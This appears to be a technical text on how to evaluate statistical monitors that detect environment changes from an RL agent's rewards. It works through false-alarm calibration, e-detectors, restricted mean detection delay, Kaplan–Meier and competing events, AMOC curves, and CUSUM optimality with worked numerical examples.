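This error is easy to calculate for a monitor that compares the average return of 50 episodes with the reference average. If returns again have a standard deviation of 200 points, this time with no weather effect, the average of 50 episodes has a standard error of 28.3 points. A tester who wants a 5% false alarm rate in a single test therefore sets the threshold 46.5 points below the reference average. But the reference average also has a standard error, which raises the probability of a false alarm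 above 5%.

| Reference episodes | Standard error of the reference average | Actual error of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 9.0% |
| 300 | 11.5 points | 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 5.0% |

The last column averages over all the reference data sets that the tester might have recorded. A tester has only one, and its error stays the same for the whole deployment. If the 100 reference episodes happen to average 20 points too high, this test has a false alarm rate of 17% each time it is run.

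Greenberg and Mannor's own tests weight rewards by their variances and correlations, so the reference data must be used to estimate these as well as the average rewards. An episode of 1,000 steps has about half a million variances and correlations if each step is treated separately, but only 820 if rewards are averaged over blocks of 25 steps.

They used 10,000 reference episodes in HalfCheetah, 5,000 in Humanoid and 3,000 in Pendulum. To check whether fewer were enough, they repeated some HalfCheetah tests with between 100 and 10,000 episodes. With 100, the largest weights were already on the right time steps, but some of the others were still noisy. With 300, the distribution of the test statistic in the unchanged environment was stable enough to set the false alarm rate reliably, and 3,000 gave almost the same results as 10,000. Detection of two changes, a 30% higher action cost and 10%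 lower gravity, was similar for every number of episodes tested.

A robot with 50-second episodes takes about four hours to record 300 episodes and almost six days to record 10,000, so the difference matters outside a simulator. However, Greenberg and Mannor varied the amount of data only for single tests with a 5% error. An online monitor's threshold depends on much rarer values of the statistic, which are harder to estimate, so setting it may well require more than 300 episodes.

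### Checking the rate on fresh runs

A tester can find many of these errors by running the finished monitor in the unchanged environment on episodes not used to set it up. Greenberg and Mannor did this with 100 new runs per environment. Each of their tests gave a false alarm in close to 5% of runs, although the rewards were neither independent nor normally distributed.

This is good evidence that BFAR works, but 100 runs are too few to measure a rate of 5% precisely. If 5 of 100 runs contain a false alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%. For runs of 50 episodes with a constant hazard, this corresponds to average run lengths of roughly 3,000 to 400 episodes. Two monitors could therefore both pass the check even if one raised false alarms several times as often as the other.

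To measure a 5% false alarm rate to within one percentage point, a tester needs about 1,800 runs in the unchanged environment. Nguyen and Huynh set their threshold on 2,000 such trials, which give about this precision. At 50 episodes per run, 1,800 runs require 90,000 cheetah episodes. This is feasible in a simulator but would take a physical robot 52 days of continuous running.

### Guarantees at any stopping time

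BFAR limits the false alarm rate over a period the tester chooses in advance. A monitor with a rate of 5% per 50 episodes has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in 500 episodes, if its hazard is constant. Other methods have guarantees that hold however long the monitor runs and that rest on mathematical proof rather than estimates from simulated runs.

These methods build on the e-process, a score that is never negative. In the unchanged environment, its expected value is at most 1 under any stopping rule that uses only the data so far. The score is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at fair or unfavourable odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. A tester who rejects it at a score of 20 therefore has a false alarm probability of at most 5%, however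 many times they check the score.

A gambler who has bet through 1,000 unchanged episodes may have little money left when the environment changes. Shin and colleagues therefore start a new e-process at every time step and add up all the scores, which is like giving the gambler a new dollar at each step. If the environment does not change, the gambler cannot expect to hold more than the total received, so the expected sum at any stopping time is at most the expected time elapsed. A sum with this property is called an e-detector. If the monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches A, the sum at the alarm is at least A, so the expected time to a false alarm, called the average run length, is also at least A.

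*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a second guarantee for the same threshold, that the probability of a false alarm within m steps is at most m/A. A tester who counts each episode as one step and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm within 50 episodes can set A to 50/0.05 = 1,000.

Here is a simple e-detector for the cheetah. Call an episode "low" if its return is below a level that only 10% of unchanged episodes fall below. The gambler's money is multiplied by 5 after a low episode and by 5/9 after any other, which is a fair bet because 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1. If Lₙ is the multiplier for episode n, the sum Mₙ follows the rule

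$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1}+1), \qquad M_0=0$$

Five low episodes at the start raise the sum to 5, 30, 155, 780 and 3,905, so the alarm comes after the fifth. If a rise in gravity makes half of all episodes low, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows by 0.51 per episode on average, so the money takes roughly 14 episodes to grow from 1 to 1,000.

E-detectors do not require independent or identically distributed data. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that the team's average points difference before the change was at most −1 and that no game's difference exceeded 80. They did not need a simulator or a model of how scores vary. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, their e-detector raised an alarm for an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

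The guarantee still requires an assumption about the unchanged environment. In the cheetah example, the probability of a low episode must never exceed 10%, whatever happened in earlier episodes. A robot that performs worse on some days than others violates this, because after several low episodes another one is more likely. The tester also has to estimate the 10% level from reference data. If the true probability is 12%, the gambler's money grows by 9% per episode on average in an unchanged environment, and the guarantee no longer holds. A cautious tester could assume 15% and adjust the multipliers, but this would increase the delay from roughly 14 episodes to 21.

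A stricter version limits the probability that a false alarm ever occurs. The gambler receives shrinking amounts that total at most one dollar, instead of a full dollar at every step. If the limit is 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the gambler's money reaches 20 dollars. Less money is available to bet on later changes, and both Shin and colleagues and Saha and Ramdas find that the delay grows with the logarithm of the onset time. For example, if the gambler receives 1/(s(s+1)) dollars in episode s, the delay is roughly 18 episodes for an onset after episode 20 and 33 for an onset after episode 1,000. With one dollar per episode, it would be about 14 in both cases.

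Saha and Ramdas study a setting in which the distribution after the change could also have been the normal one. The strict guarantee then makes the mean delay infinite, because the monitor must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm on data that follow this distribution from the start. If the data before the onset could also have come from this distribution, there is some chance that the monitor never raises an alarm after a real change. They therefore prove a bound on the delay that holds with high probability, instead of a bound on the mean delay.

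The guarantees are upper limits, and the actual false alarm rate may be much lower. In the cheetah example, the sum jumps past 1,000 and can be as high as 5,000 at the alarm. Because the bets are exactly fair, the average run length equals the average sum at the alarm, so it is between 1,000 and 5,000 episodes. The gap between the guaranteed and actual rates can be wider for a variant that uses the largest of the gamblers' scores instead of their sum. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when both use the same threshold, since it never raises its alarm later than the variant does.

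If a tester compares this e-detector with a BFAR monitor whose false alarm rate is exactly 5% per 50 episodes, the e-detector may look slow only because its actual false alarm rate is lower. To compare them fairly, the tester replaces the e-detector's proven threshold with one set by simulation. The tester uses the reference data to simulate runs of 50 episodes in the unchanged environment, records the highest score in each run, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of these highest scores exceed.

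## Detection rate, detection delay and runs without an alarm

Once all monitors have the same false alarm rate, the tester runs them through an environment change and records when each one first raises an alarm. Some runs end without an alarm, and the way the tester counts them can change which monitor appears faster.

### Definitions

Let v be the onset, A the time of the first alarm and H the evaluation horizon. If the monitor never raises an alarm, A is infinite. The detection rate R and the detection delay X are

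$$R=P(A\le v+H \mid A\ge v), \qquad X=A-v$$

The condition A ≥ v limits the calculation to runs with no alarm before onset. Testers average the delay in two ways. M is the mean delay among detected runs, and μ is the restricted mean delay, which counts every run without an alarm as if its delay were H:

$$M=E[X\mid 0\le X\le H], \qquad \mu=E[\min(X,H)\mid X\ge 0]$$

Medical statisticians use μ for survival times. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, propose it for clinical trials, where μ is the life expectancy up to a chosen time. The ordinary mean of X is infinite if the monitor has any chance of never raising an alarm, so it cannot replace μ.

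The rate and the two means are connected:

$$\mu=R\,M+(1-R)\,H$$

A reader who knows R, M and H can therefore calculate μ.

### Alarms before onset

Runs with an alarm before onset count toward neither the detection rate nor the delay, but the tester should still report how many there were. With a false alarm rate of 5% per 50 episodes and a constant hazard, about 2 runs in 100 will have an alarm before onset if the onset comes after 20 episodes, and about 40 in 100 will if it comes after 500. If many more runs do, the monitor's threshold is probably too loose.

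Counting an alarm raised before the onset as an immediate detection would be a serious mistake. With this counting, the monitor described earlier, which raises alarms after a random 10% of episodes, would have a delay of zero in 88% of runs with an onset after 20 episodes.

A tester can keep runs with false alarms by resetting the monitor after each one, as an operator might after finding nothing wrong, and waiting for the next alarm. The tester should report this choice, because a reset shortly before the change begins leaves the lookback window nearly empty and can affect the detection delay.

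### What a blind monitor would score

A blind monitor, whose signal does not respond to the change, has a detection rate above zero because of false alarms, and this rate grows with the horizon. If the false alarm rate is 5% per 50 episodes and the hazard is constant, the blind monitor's detection rate is 5% at a horizon of 50 episodes and 18.5% at 200. A real monitor with a detection rate of 20% is therefore clearly better than chance at 50 episodes but hardly better at 200.

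The tester can correct for this. Let f be the blind monitor's detection rate, and let d be the share of runs in which the change itself leads to an alarm. If chance alarms are independent of the alarms that the change causes, a monitor misses only the runs that have neither, so R = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − f) and

$$d=\frac{R-f}{1-f}$$

When f is 5%, a detection rate of 40% corresponds to a d of 36.8%, and a detection rate of 10% corresponds to a d of 5.3%.

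The blind monitor's few alarms fall almost evenly over the 50 episodes, so its mean delay among detected runs is about 25 episodes. By this measure, it looks faster than a monitor that detects every change after 30 episodes. The restricted mean delays are 48.8 episodes for the blind monitor and 30 for the other, which puts them in the right order.

### A faster monitor that looks slower

The same problem affects monitors that do respond to the change. Suppose a tester runs two monitors on the same 100 changed runs, with H at 50 episodes. Monitor 1 detects the change in 40 runs, each time after 3 episodes. Monitor 2 detects it after 2 episodes in the same 40 runs and after 15 episodes in the other 60 runs.

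| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 40% | 100% |
| Delay in the 40 easier runs | 3 episodes | 2 episodes |
| Delay in the 60 harder runs | no alarm | 15 episodes |
| Mean delay among detected runs | 3 episodes | 9.8 episodes |
| Restricted mean delay | 31.2 episodes | 9.8 episodes |

Monitor 2 is faster in every run, but its mean delay among detected runs is more than three times as long as monitor 1's. This is because monitor 2's average includes longer delays from the 60 harder runs, which monitor 1 misses. The tester could cut monitor 2's average from 9.8 episodes to 2 by switching it off 14 episodes after onset.

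The restricted mean ranks the monitors correctly because it includes all 100 runs for both. It is (40 × 3 + 60 × 50)/100 = 31.2 for monitor 1 and (40 × 2 + 60 × 15)/100 = 9.8 for monitor 2. Comparing the monitors only on the 40 runs in which both detect the change would also rank them correctly, with mean delays of 3 and 2, but would leave out the runs in which they differ most.

Published studies treat runs without an alarm differently. Greenberg and Mannor plot the delay only for runs that ended with a detection and show the detection rate next to it. For runs without an alarm, Mittag and colleagues record the horizon, which is 334 steps in their experiment.

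A restricted mean also needs to be reported with the detection rate. One detector that Mittag and colleagues test has a mean delay of 271.9 steps, with each miss counted as 334 steps. At most 81% of its runs can therefore have lacked an alarm, but the mean alone does not show whether the detector missed most changes or detected most of them late.

### The horizon can change the winner

The restricted mean depends on H, and sometimes the ranking of monitors does too. For example, Monitor 3 detects 70% of changes after 1 episode and never detects the rest, while Monitor 4 detects every change after 12 episodes.

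| Horizon | Restricted mean, monitor 3 | Restricted mean, monitor 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 episodes | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 | 12 |
| 50 episodes | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 50 = 15.7 | 12 |

Monitor 4's alarms all come within both horizons, so its restricted mean stays at 12 episodes. Monitor 3 has no alarm in 30% of runs, so its restricted mean grows by 0.3 episodes for each extra episode in the horizon. The two means are equal at a horizon of about 38 episodes.

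A tester who chooses the horizon after seeing the results can choose which monitor ranks best. Royston and Parmar insist that researchers state the horizon explicitly, and they suggest exploring other values in the analysis.

The best horizon H depends on what would happen without an alarm. If an engineer inspects the robot 20 episodes after the onset and is certain to notice the problem, a later alarm has no value, and H should be 20. In practice, nobody knows when a person would notice. *A Generalization of the AMOC Curve* (Shen, Wong and Cooper, 2006) deals with this problem for disease outbreaks, which doctors may recognise without software. It calculates the expected warning time, which is how long before the doctors' discovery an alarm comes. (An AMOC curve plots the detection delay against the false alarm rate.)

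Their formula carries over to a robot. Suppose an engineer inspects it at times t₁ to tₘ after the onset and notices the problem with probability p at each inspection. For an alarm with delay x, the expected warning time is

$$W(x)=(1-p)^m\max(0,t_m-x)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}p\,(1-p)^{i-1}\max(0,t_i-x)$$

The sum covers the cases in which the engineer first notices the problem at inspection i. The term before it covers the case in which the engineer never notices, and counts the warning time up to the last inspection. A missed change has a warning time of zero.

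If the engineer inspects the robot every 10 episodes up to episode 50 and has a 50% chance of noticing each time, the average warning is 12.9 episodes for monitor 3 and 8.4 for monitor 4. If the engineer never notices anything, p is zero and the average warning is H − μ, which is 34.3 episodes for monitor 3 and 38 for monitor 4. Monitor 3 is better when someone else is likely to discover the problem soon, because its misses then matter little.

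Shen and colleagues applied the formula to an algorithm for detecting simulated anthrax outbreaks. With fewer than 0.1 false alerts per hour, the expected warning time was under half an hour when doctors had more than a 5% chance of diagnosing each case themselves.

### The cumulative detection curve

A tester can avoid relying on one horizon by plotting the share of runs with an alarm within t episodes of the onset, for every t up to H:

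$$F(t)=P(X\le t\mid X\ge 0)$$

This is the cumulative detection curve, and its height at H is the detection rate. The four invented monitors have these values:

| Episodes after onset | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 | Monitor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 70% | 0% |
| 12 | 40% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| 15 | 40% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
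| 50 | 40% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

The restricted mean delay is the area above this curve and below the 100% line, from the onset to the horizon:

$$\mu(H)=\int_0^H \bigl(1-F(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

At time t, a share 1 − F(t) of the runs has had no alarm. Adding up these shares over time gives the average wait per run. With monitor 2, the share is 100% for the first 2 episodes and 60% for the next 13, so the average is 2 + 0.6 × 13 = 9.8 episodes, as before.

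Monitor 2's curve is never below monitor 1's, so monitor 1 cannot look better on the restricted mean at any horizon. The curves of monitors 3 and 4 cross at 12 episodes. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* warns that the difference between two restricted means can change sign when survival curves cross before the horizon. This change may come well after the crossing. Monitor 4 has the higher detection rate from episode 12 on, but because it starts late, its restricted mean is better only for horizons beyond about 38 episodes. When curves cross, the tester can plot the restricted mean against the horizon, an approach that Ambrogi, Iacobelli and Andersen (2022) develop for medical data in *Analyzing differences between restricted mean survival time curves using pseudo-values*.

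The curve also gives the median delay, which is the time at which the curve reaches 50%. The median does not depend on the horizon if the monitor detects at least half the changes within it. But the median does not reflect how the monitor performs in the slower half of the runs. For example, Monitor 3 has a median delay of 1 episode even though it misses 30% of the changes.

### Runs of unequal length

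The calculations above need only simple averages if the tester observes every run until it has an alarm or reaches the horizon. This is usually easy to arrange in a simulator. On physical robots, some runs stop early, for example because the working day ends. For these censored runs, the tester knows only that the delay is longer than the time observed.

The standard method for such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each time tᵢ when an alarm occurs, the tester counts the runs still under observation without an alarm, nᵢ, and the alarms at that moment, dᵢ. The estimated share of runs without an alarm by time t is

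$$1-\hat F(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Suppose a tester has 10 runs and a horizon of 50 episodes. Four runs have an alarm after 5 episodes, and two stop after 20 episodes without one. Of the other four, two have an alarm after 30 episodes and two reach the horizon without an alarm. After episode 5, the share without an alarm is 6/10. At episode 30, two of the four runs still under observation have an alarm, so the share falls to 0.6 × (1 − 2/4) = 0.3. The estimated detection rate is 70%, and the restricted mean delay is 5 + 0.6 × 25 + 0.3 × 20 = 26 episodes.

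| Treatment of the two short runs | Detection rate | Restricted mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier | 70% | 26 episodes |
| Leave them out | 75% | 22.5 episodes |
| Count them as misses, with a delay of 50 | 60% | 28 episodes |
| Count them as misses, with a delay of 20 | 60% | 22 episodes |

Leaving out the short runs overstates the detection rate, because all of them had gone 20 episodes without an alarm. Counting them as misses understates it, because some would have had an alarm later. The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that, from episode 20 on, the short runs would have had alarms at the same rate as the four longer runs, half of which had an alarm.

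*Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs* (2026) uses this estimator to calculate the restricted mean when researchers have followed some patients for less than the full horizon. Royston and Parmar caution that calculating the area directly from a Kaplan–Meier curve may be unreliable, and prefer to fit a smooth curve first. Neither method provides data beyond the longest run, so if that run lasts 40 episodes, the tester should lower the horizon to 40 rather than guess how the curve continues.

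### When a fall ends the run

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is valid only if the reason a run stopped is unrelated to when the alarm would have come. The end of a working day meets this condition, but a fall or crash usually doesn't, because a robot that falls and breaks was probably badly affected by the change. Statisticians call such a fall a competing event, because it ends the wait for an alarm and any later alarm would come too late to prevent the damage.

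Suppose 100 walking robots start carrying a heavier load at the onset. After 5 episodes, 60 of them fall and break without an alarm. The monitor raises an alarm for the other 40 at episode 10. If the tester treats the falls as ordinary censoring, all 40 robots still under observation at episode 10 have an alarm, so the estimated detection rate is 100% and the restricted mean delay is 10 episodes, even though the monitor raised no alarm for 60 of the 100 robots.

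The tester should instead estimate the probability that an alarm comes before a fall, called the cumulative incidence of alarms. Let Ŝ(tᵢ−) be the estimated share of robots that have had neither an alarm nor a fall just before time tᵢ. Then

$$\hat F_{\text{alarm}}(t)=\sum_{t_i\le t}\hat S(t_i-)\,\frac{d_i}{n_i}$$

In the example, 40% of the robots are still standing and have had no alarm just before episode 10. All of them have an alarm at episode 10, so the detection rate is 0.4 × 40/40 = 40%. The formula still works for runs that stop because the working day ends.

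For the restricted mean, the tester can count each fall without an alarm as a delay equal to the horizon H. With H = 50 episodes, the mean is (40 × 10 + 60 × 50)/100 = 34 episodes. If the tester counted the delay only up to the fall, the mean would be 7 episodes, and earlier falls would lower it further, making the monitor look better.

An operator who switches off a robot because it moves strangely also creates a competing event. But if a simulator puts a fallen robot back on its feet and starts the next episode, the run and its monitoring continue.

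### Delay against false alarm rate

A ranking of monitors at one false alarm rate may not hold at another. *Activity Monitoring* (Fawcett and Provost, 1999) introduced the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve, which shows whether the ranking changes. It plots mean delay against the false alarm rate, with one point for each alarm threshold.

In *Generalized AMOC Curves For Evaluation and Improvement of Event Surveillance*, Jiang, Cooper and Neill (2009) describe how to construct the AMOC curve for systems that monitor hospital data for disease outbreaks. For a given threshold, they calculate the false alarm rate as the share of ordinary days on which the score exceeds the threshold. They then add simulated outbreaks to the data and count the days until the score first exceeds the same threshold. If it never does, the delay is the length of the outbreak plus an optional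 penalty. The false alarm rate and the average delay give one point on the curve, and other thresholds give the rest.

If all outbreaks have the same length and the penalty is zero, this average is the restricted mean delay. A penalty has the same effect as lengthening the horizon only for the missed runs. For example, at a horizon of 20 episodes, a penalty of 18 episodes raises monitor 3's score from 6.7 to 0.7 + 0.3 × (20 + 18) = 12.1, slightly worse than monitor 4's score of 12.

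The next table gives points on two AMOC curves. Episode returns are independent and normally distributed, and the change lowers the expected return by two standard deviations. One monitor tests each episode's return, and the other tests the average return of each block of five episodes. The change begins at the start of a block.

| False alarm rate per 50 episodes | Restricted mean delay, single episodes | Restricted mean delay, blocks of five |
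|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 episodes | 5.5 episodes |
| 5% | 7.2 episodes | 5.1 episodes |
| 20% | 3.7 episodes | 5.0 episodes |
| 50% | 2.4 episodes | 5.0 episodes |

At strict false alarm rates, a single bad episode rarely triggers an alarm, and the monitor that averages over a block of episodes is faster. At loose rates, the other monitor can often raise an alarm after one bad episode, while the averaging monitor has to wait for its block to finish. A tester should therefore compare the curves only at false alarm rates that an operator would accept.

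AMOC curves can also help the tester choose an alarm rule. Jiang and colleagues added simulated outbreaks to real emergency department records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. At every false alarm rate, one surveillance program detected influenza outbreaks sooner when users waited for two consecutive days above the threshold instead of one. Waiting can speed up detection because it filters out isolated high scores, which allows a lower threshold at the same false alarm rate.

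Their false alarm rate counts days, so a faulty record that keeps the score high for two days counts twice. A rate that counts runs with at least one alarm would count it once. The tester has to use the same definition for every curve in a diagram.

The mean delay on an AMOC curve does not separate misses from late alarms. Kleinman and Abrams (2006), in *Evaluating outbreak detection methods using simulations*, point out that a method with perfect sensitivity and specificity is useless if it detects outbreaks too late. They add time to detection as a third dimension to the usual curve of sensitivity against false positives. For monitors of trained agents, cumulative detection curves at two or three false alarm rates are a simpler way to show both misses and late alarms.

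### Steps, episodes or return lost

Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a delay in episodes converts directly into steps. The conversion changes when a failure ends the episode early. If a robot that used to walk for 1,000 steps now falls after 100, a delay of 5 episodes lasts 500 steps instead of 5,000. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the delay in both steps, which measure the time before the alarm, and episodes, which count the failed attempts.

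Neither unit measures how much harm a delay causes. *Activity Monitoring* (Provost, 2001) shows the call records of a telephone account that a fraudster has started to use. The third fraudulent call comes 5 minutes after the first, and the fourth comes 44 hours later. An alarm at the fourth call instead of the third comes nearly two days later, but the fraudster gains only one more 37-second call. Provost compares fraud detectors by their cost in dollars.

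For a trained agent, the corresponding cost is the return lost before the alarm. If a change lowers the expected return by L per episode and the delay is in episodes, the loss up to the horizon is

$$\text{return lost}=L\times\min(X,H)$$

For a single change, this multiplies every delay by the same number, so the ranking of monitors stays the same. The ranking can differ when the tester combines several changes. Suppose the agent loses 2,000 points per episode under a severe change and 45 under a mild one, and H is again 50 episodes.

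| | Delay, severe change | Delay, mild change | Restricted mean delay | Total return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 5 | 1 episode | no alarm | 25.5 episodes | 4,250 points |
| Monitor 6 | 3 episodes | 10 episodes | 6.5 episodes | 6,450 points |

Monitor 5 has a much longer restricted mean delay than monitor 6 but saves more return, because the agent loses more return in two episodes under the severe change than in 40 under the mild one. The total also depends on how often each change occurs. If the mild change is ten times as common as the severe one, the totals are 24,500 points for monitor 5 and 10,500 for monitor 6.

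When a change is gradual, the tester has to add up the loss episode by episode. If the loss grows by 10 points per episode, the agent loses 10 + 20 + … + 100 = 550 points before an alarm that comes after 10 episodes. With the full loss of 100 points per episode from the onset, it would lose 1,000 points over the same delay. Measuring delay by lost return therefore penalises a late alarm less when the early part of a change does little harm.

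## How short the delay can be in theory

An AMOC curve compares only the monitors that a tester has. Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, studies the shortest delay that any monitor can achieve under a given limit on false alarms. For simple data, this shortest delay is known exactly, and a simple monitor achieves it.

### CUSUM

The earliest control charts, which Shewhart designed for quality control in factories, test each measurement separately. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out that this can cause unacceptable delays in detecting small changes. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which adds up the evidence from successive measurements.

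For the cheetah, let zₙ be the number of standard deviations by which the return of episode n falls short of the normal average. The CUSUM score is

$$C_n=\max(0,\;C_{n-1}+z_n-k), \qquad C_0=0$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when Cₙ exceeds the threshold h. The constant k is the reference value. In an unchanged environment the shortfalls average zero, so subtracting k pulls the score down. The maximum stops it at zero, because otherwise a long run of normal episodes would build up a large negative sum that a real fall would first have to cancel. After a fall of δ standard deviations, the score rises by δ − k per episode on average.

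The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) give k = δ/2 as the best choice for detecting a fall of δ. For normally distributed data and k = 0.5, they list a threshold of 2.849 for an average run length of 100 and 5.071 for an average run length of 1,000.

This example uses the lower threshold to keep it short. Suppose normal returns average 4,850 with a standard deviation of 200, and the expected return falls by 200 points at the start of episode 4.

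| Episode | Return | Shortfall z | z − 0.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,790 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4,650 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4,930 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 4,570 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4,690 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4,450 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 4,770 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 4,590 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

The alarm comes at the end of episode 8, after a delay of five episodes. A chart that tests each episode separately, with the same average run length of 100, raises an alarm only when a single return is at least 2.33 standard deviations below average, and none of these eight returns is that low.

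### Two definitions of the worst case

The mean delay depends on when the change begins, so the theory looks at the worst onset. Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, takes the mean delay for each onset v, over runs without an earlier alarm, and uses the largest of these means. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, had used a stricter criterion, which also assumes the least favourable data before the onset. With A as the time of the alarm and Y₁, Y₂, … as the data, the two criteria are

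$$\text{Pollak: } \sup_v E_v[A-v\mid A\ge v], \qquad \text{Lorden: } \sup_v\,\operatorname{ess\,sup}\,E_v[(A-v)^+\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{v-1}]$$

Here "sup" means the largest value over all onsets, "ess sup" means the largest value over all histories that can occur, and the plus sign replaces negative delays with zero.

For CUSUM the two are equal. Its score cannot fall below zero, so the worst history is any that leaves the score at zero when the change begins, as in the table. If the score had been 1.0 after episode 3, the alarm would have come at the end of episode 6. Test runs will therefore have a slightly shorter mean delay than the theory gives if the score is sometimes above zero when the change begins.

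For other monitors, the choice of criterion can matter. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a result by Moustakides in which an adversary chooses when the change starts to make the delay as long as possible. Lorden's criterion applies if the adversary can see the data, and Pollak's applies if the adversary knows only how well the monitor performs. No adversary times most changes in a robot's surroundings, so Lorden's criterion is rather pessimistic for them.

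### The information bound

How fast a monitor can detect a change depends on how different the data become. Let f₀ be the probability density of an observation before the change and f₁ its density afterwards. The logarithm of f₁/f₀ is positive for an observation that is more likely after the change than before it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of this logarithm over data from the changed environment:

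$$D(f_1\Vert f_0)=E_1\!\left[\ln\frac{f_1(Y)}{f_0(Y)}\right]$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Lorden showed that, for a large average run length γ, the smallest possible worst-case delay is approximately

$$\text{least delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D(f_1\Vert f_0)}$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to text from language models and explains it intuitively. Each observation after the change supplies D nats of evidence on average, and the monitor must collect ln γ nats before it raises an alarm to achieve an average run length of γ.

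CUSUM reaches this limit. In its general form, it adds ln(f₁/f₀) for each observation and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold b. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, its average run length grows in proportion to e^b and its delay grows like b/D. The delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of the average run length. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, at any average run length, if the observations are independent and the tester knows both distributions.

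For a normal distribution whose mean falls by δ standard deviations, the logarithm is δ(z − δ/2). The general CUSUM score is then the earlier score multiplied by δ, which is why the best reference value is δ/2. After the change, z averages δ, so D = δ × δ/2 = δ²/2.

For an average run length of 1,000 episodes, the minimum delay is ln 1,000/D, or 6.91/D. This run length is close to the 975 episodes that correspond to a false alarm rate of 5% per 50 episodes. For a fall of one standard deviation, D is 0.5 and the minimum delay is about 14 episodes. For a fall of half a standard deviation, D is 0.125 and the minimum delay is about 55 episodes, four times as long. Making the average run length ten times longer adds ln 10/D to the minimum delay, which is 4.6 episodes for the larger fall and 18.4 for the smaller.

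### How rough the approximation is

The formula becomes exact only as the average run length approaches infinity. *XCHART Statement*, a page of documentation for the statistics software SAS, tabulates numerically calculated CUSUM delays, which show how far off the formula is at realistic run lengths. In each row below, k is half the fall.

| Fall (standard deviations) | Average run length | Delay by the formula | Tabulated CUSUM delay |
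|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 931 | 13.7 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 2,553 | 15.7 | 12.4 |
| 0.5 | 737 | 52.8 | 28.8 |
| 0.5 | 2,072 | 61.1 | 36.7 |

(Veeravalli and Banerjee count an alarm on the first changed observation as a delay of zero, so their figures would be one lower than the tabulated ones.)

CUSUM's delay is shorter than the formula's minimum in every row. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem doesn't apply to any particular finite average run length. The formula assumes that a threshold of b gives an average run length of e^b. In the first row b is 5 and e⁵ is 148, but the actual average run length is 931, so CUSUM needs a much lower threshold for that run length than the formula assumes.

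The error is nearly constant, at about 3 episodes for the larger fall and 24 for the smaller, so the formula predicts well how the delay changes with the average run length. Between the first two rows, it predicts an increase of 2.0 episodes, and the table gives 1.99. But for a fall of half a standard deviation, the predicted delay would be within 10% of the true delay only at average run lengths above 10¹⁴ episodes.

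An approximation by Siegmund, which Bourazas quotes, is much closer at ordinary values:

$$\text{run length}\approx\frac{e^{2\kappa(h+1.166)}-2\kappa(h+1.166)-1}{2\kappa^2}$$

Setting κ = k gives the average run length without a change, and κ = k − δ gives the mean delay after a fall of δ. At an average run length of 1,000, the mean delay is 10.5 episodes for a fall of one standard deviation and 31 for a fall of half a standard deviation. The 30% rise in action cost discussed earlier lowers the cheetah's return by 45 points. If returns have a standard deviation of 200, this is a fall of 0.225 standard deviations, and the optimal delay is about 96 episodes. Within a horizon of 50 episodes, even the best monitor of episode returns would miss many such changes.

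### What reward streams do to the premises

The classical theory assumes that observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are both known. None of these assumptions fully holds for rewards from a running agent.

Dependence between observations mainly affects false alarms. Bourazas applies a CUSUM with a nominal average run length of 200 to data in which neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5, and the actual average run length is 38. In HalfCheetah, correlations between rewards last for hundreds of steps, so a CUSUM that treats each step as an independent sample could raise false alarms far more often than this.

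Lai extended the theory to dependent data in 1998. His version of CUSUM compares how likely each observation is in the two environments, given all the earlier observations. The bound keeps its form, with D replaced by I, the long-run average evidence per observation. To apply this here, the tester needs a model of how each reward depends on the rewards before it, in both environments. The average evidence must also settle at I regardless of the data before the onset. Within an episode, some steps reveal much more about a change than others, so the average can settle only over many episodes. The theorem therefore gives no bound on how soon an alarm can come within the first changed episode.

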